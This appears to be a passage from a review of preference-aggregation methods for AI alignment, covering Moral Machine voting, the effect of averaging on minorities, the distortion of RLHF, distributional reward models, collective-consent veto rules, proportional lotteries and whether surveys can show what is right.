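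To check how much the summary changes decisions, Noothigattu and colleagues compared it with the Borda count applied to rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. On 3,000 test cases from the Moral Machine, the winners matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. The summary therefore closely reproduces the results of the individual models, but this comparison doesn't test whether those models describe the voters accurately. In a simulation with 30 comparisons per voter, estimated weights led to the same winner as the true weights 84.3% of the time with ten features and 74.6% with 20. The Moral Machine data have 23 features and only about 14 comparisons per voter. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out in the average, and note that a hierarchical model like that of Kim and colleagues would help.

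Averaging also gives more influence to voters who answer consistently, because their estimated weights are larger.

The same approach may be easier to defend on a smaller scale. Some of the researchers helped develop a version for a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

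### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine what the averaging step does when a population has two groups with different values. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that everyone in a group has the same weights and that each group's weight vector has length 1. They then examine how often the averaged weights lead to the minority's preferred choice in dilemmas where the groups disagree.

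One might expect a 30% minority to win 30% of these disputes. It wins less, and its share falls as the groups' values move further apart. In this model, a 30% minority would get:

| Angle between the groups' weights | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 30% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 180° (opposite values) | 0% |

When the groups want opposite things, the minority's weights cancel only part of the majority's. The average weight vector is shorter but still points in the majority's direction, and only its direction affects decisions. The minority therefore loses most in these cases, which are also where it has the most at stake.

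The minority does worse if people misreport their preferences. The majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true weights exactly, whatever the minority reports. Suppose a 30% minority exaggerates by reporting weights at right angles to the majority's true ones. The majority can cancel this by tilting its own report about 25° in the opposite direction. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports that neither group could improve on. If the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed, there is no equilibrium.

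These results hold only if each group knows the other's size and values, and people report their weights directly. One visitor among 1.3 million has almost no effect on the average and little reason to plan such a strategy. An organised campaign on a public website would be a more realistic danger, especially if its members answered with perfect consistency to increase their estimated weights.

Feffer and colleagues consider taking the median of each weight instead of the average. In their model this removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

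### How much average utility can a rule lose?

Another way to compare rules is to ask how far they fall short of the best possible average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define the distortion of a method as

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

in the worst case over all populations, with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half of what was possible. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose by the Bradley-Terry rule after multiplying utility differences by a number β. With β at 5, someone who gives one option a utility of 1 and the other 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

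Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison, the distortion of every possible method is at least

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. An example shows why. Suppose one policy gives 5% of people a utility of 1 and everyone else 0. Each of many other policies gives that 5% nothing and the remaining 95% a utility of about 0.02. The first policy has an average utility of 0.05, compared with about 0.02 for the others. Yet every pair of policies splits the vote 50–50, because the weak preferences of many people exactly offset the strong preferences of a few. No method could tell from these votes which policy is best, so it would almost certainly pick one of the others.

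Gölz and colleagues then compare two training methods. In the table, the limit is a cap on how far the trained model may move from the original one, and the figures are approximations for large β:

| Method | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning (maximal lottery) | β/2 | β/2 |
| Standard RLHF (Borda count) | At least β | Grows at least exponentially with β |

Nash learning therefore has the lowest possible distortion. The distortion of standard RLHF can be arbitrarily large, even for a fixed β, if the two options in a comparison pair are not drawn independently.

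These bounds are for worst-case populations, and the loss in real populations may be much smaller. The bounds also take average utility as the goal, which a developer might reject. In the example above, the policy with the highest average utility is one that 95% of people find slightly worse than any alternative.

### Penalties for inequality and disagreement

Average utility doesn't take into account how benefits are distributed. In the colour example, blue has a slightly higher average than red, but it gives two people nothing. Several rules penalise that:

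| Rule | Red | Blue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.58 | 0.60 | Blue |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | 0.41 | 0.36 | Red |
| Average of the square roots of utilities | 0.73 | 0.60 | Red |
| Utility of the worst-off person | 0.30 | 0 | Red |

Subtracting the standard deviation is simple but can penalise an improvement that harms nobody. Suppose five people each have a utility of 0.2, and one of them rises to 1. With a penalty of one full standard deviation, the score falls from 0.20 to 0.04. Averaging square roots avoids this because a gain for anybody raises the score. A gain of the same size raises it more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

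These rules need more information than an average. The standard deviation depends on the second moment, which researchers can't identify from one comparison per person. In a large survey, the person who appears worst off may be the one whose weights the researcher estimated least accurately. All four rules also assume that one person's utility of 0.3 means the same as another's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related rule on chatbot responses. Their reward models estimate a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single score. A cautious developer can then judge a response by the bottom of its distribution, so that a response some people would hate scores badly even if its average is high. The training data combined two sets of comparisons, one in which annotators chose the more helpful response and one in which they chose the less harmful. The test used jailbreaks,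 which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Reward model | Jailbreaks where it preferred the harmful answer | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, judged by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious rule, since the distributional model did worse than the standard one when judged by its average. The disagreement in these data was between two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how the rule would handle moral disagreement between people. In that setting, the rule could give even a very small group a near veto over any response the group strongly disliked.

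### Collective consent

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask who should have such a veto, and over what. Their rules determine which options a society should permit and leave the final choice to a later step. Each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable. The researchers give three reasons to reject an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

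The simplest rule permits every option that at least half the people accept, but it covers only the first reason. In the colour example, suppose the first two people accept red and green, and the other three accept red and blue. Red then has five supporters, blue three and green two, so the rule permits red and blue.

To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues give each group a veto in proportion to its size. In a population of n people, a group of s people can block an option if none of them accept it and they all rank more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options above it. The first two people make up 40% of the population, so to block blue they need to agree that more than 60% of the options are better. They both rank red and green above blue, which is two thirds of the options, so they can block it. The other three can block green in the same way, which leaves only red.

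One person alone could not have blocked blue, because they would have to prefer more than 80% of the options to it. The rule also depends on which options are listed. If someone added two near-copies of blue, and the first two people ranked them below the original, they would prefer only two of the five options to blue and their veto would fail.

A proportional veto alone can permit very unpopular options if the people who dislike them don't agree on what is better. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a version in which a group's power to block an option depends on the group's size relative to the number of people who accept that option. This lets a majority block any option it finds unacceptable. If everyone else accepts the options a group opposes, a group with a tenth of the population can block about 11% of all options, and one with two fifths can block about 67%. A further step removes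 options that lose to better ones in pairwise votes, so if some options are acceptable to everybody, only those remain.

Dong and colleagues applied these rules to several datasets, including CoVal, in which people ranked four chatbot responses to each prompt and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 of 319 cases, the simple majority rule permitted a response that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. In 52 cases, the proportional veto permitted a response that most people found unacceptable. Their recommended version permitted neither kind of response in any of the cases.

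Their Moral Machine experiment is much further removed from real opinions. The 137 "voters" are countries, each with one list of weights estimated from the choices of website visitors from that country. The options are 100 randomly generated policies. Nobody said which policies were acceptable, so the researchers assumed that a country accepts either a fixed share of the policies it ranks highest (20%, 30% or 40%) or the policies that match its choices in most of the dilemmas where it has a strong preference.

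In all 60 runs of this experiment, at least one policy was acceptable to every country. The simple majority rule never permitted a policy that a minority of countries could have blocked, but it always permitted some that lacked unanimous support. The experiment shows how the rules behave when voters are very similar. It doesn't show that the world agrees on the ethics of self-driving cars, because averaging each country's answers removes the disagreement among its citizens before the rules are applied, and the visitors were volunteers.

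### One policy or a proportional mix?

All these methods except random dictatorship can leave a large minority with no influence over the result. If 60% of people prefer blue and 40% prefer red, a distributionally pluralistic system would answer blue 60% of the time and red 40% of the time. This is the same as random dictatorship, which chooses a random person for each decision and follows that person's preferences.

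Feffer and colleagues show that random dictatorship solves both problems they found with averaging. A 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average, however far apart the groups are. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if the system selects that person, and the system then does exactly what the report says. Proportionality also keeps a small change in opinion from having a large effect. If support for blue fell from 51% to 49%, a majority rule would switch completely, while a proportional system would hardly change.

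A developer who draws lots can do so once for the whole system or separately for each decision. A single draw would give a 30% minority a 30% chance of deciding everything. Separate draws would give it about 30% of the decisions, which is closer to what people usually mean by proportional influence.

A developer also has to choose whether to reproduce the shares of preference types (70 to 30 in the rescue-boat example) or the shares of answers (53 to 47). A system that samples from the answers reproduces people's errors along with their moral disagreement.

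The case for drawing lots is weaker when a decision can cause grave harm. Feffer and colleagues report that economists have called random dictatorship unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person selected. They also note that the economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions", and suggest that the ethics of self-driving cars may involve such decisions.

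Frequent use makes the problem worse. If 1% of people think that homeless people's lives count for less, a system that samples views in proportion will act on this opinion in about 100 of every 10,000 decisions, while a majority rule would never act on it. People left to die would also have good reason to complain that the system chose at random, when most people would have wanted it to save them.

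Lotteries can still be fair in some grave cases, such as the coin flips between kidney patients in Dickerson and colleagues' study. But a coin flip gives each patient an equal chance, whereas random dictatorship gives each opinion a chance proportional to its popularity. If 90% of people favour younger patients, other people's views about age reduce an older patient's chance to 10%.

One compromise is to rule out unacceptable options first and sample only from the rest. A chatbot could vary its answers about which of two good causes to support, but not about whether to help someone commit a murder. The collective consent rules offer one way to decide which options are unacceptable, although in the colour example they leave only red, so sampling would make no difference. A system that can explain itself, unlike a car with failed brakes, may not need to choose at all, since an Overton-pluralistic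 answer can present both views to every user.

### Does a count of opinions show what is right?

A more basic objection, which no aggregation rule can answer, is that a survey shows what people think but not whether they are right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker say that inferring what is right from what people think derives an "ought" from an "is". If most people in a society approved of slavery, a system that followed an accurate estimate of their preferences would support slavery.

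They still see a use for surveys. In their proposal, ethical principles determine what a system may do, and observations of people supply the facts needed to apply those principles. For example, a principle might forbid deception. Whether a particular advertisement is deceptive depends on how people understand it, which a survey can measure, but the survey would not determine whether deception is wrong.

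Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences adequately represent human values, and they argue that some values can't be placed on a common scale. They propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. A negotiated standard can include reasons, exceptions and rights, which a list of weights leaves out.

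One reply appeals to legitimacy. People may have a right to influence rules that affect them even if they sometimes choose badly, just as an elected government can have the authority to pass an unwise law. Noothigattu and colleagues propose using society's view as an approximation of the correct principles, because philosophers have not agreed on what those are. They would give priority to ethical and legal principles where these are available, and use the vote for the remaining cases.

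The argument from legitimacy supports asking people more than it supports statistically estimating what they would have said. Elections are legitimate partly because citizens know they are voting, hear arguments beforehand and can reverse the result later. Visitors to the Moral Machine had not agreed to write rules for self-driving cars, and most people affected by those cars never visited the site. A majority's authority also has limits in a democracy, because constitutional rights protect people from some decisions, however popular.

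A second reply is that opinions are evidence. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a similar argument that individual moral mistakes may cancel out when many people's views are combined. But if each person instead has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because of a shared prejudice, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

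The same problem affects Martinho and colleagues' approach to moral uncertainty, which uses the classes' shares as degrees of confidence. An outlook shared by 65% of people doesn't necessarily have a 65% chance of being correct. A system could use the shares as a starting point when it has no better evidence, as long as arguments and new facts can change its confidence even when the survey results stay the same.

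A third reply is to aggregate the views people would hold after careful thought instead of their first reactions. Feffer and colleagues cite research suggesting that voting works better when people also discuss the issues. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States on how society should settle moral disagreements. The respondents disagreed strongly about questions such as abortion, but they generally favoured deciding policy through some process of reflection, such as democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts or a long period of thought. They still favoured such processes on the whole when asked to imagine that better-informed and well-intentioned people had used one and reached a conclusion opposite to their own.

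This suggests that people who disagree about a moral question may still agree on how to settle it. But it's easier to accept an unwelcome result in a hypothetical question than in real life, and nobody yet knows what an ideal process of reflection would conclude. The survey is also a count of opinions, so it can show that a process would be widely accepted but can't prove that its conclusions would be right.
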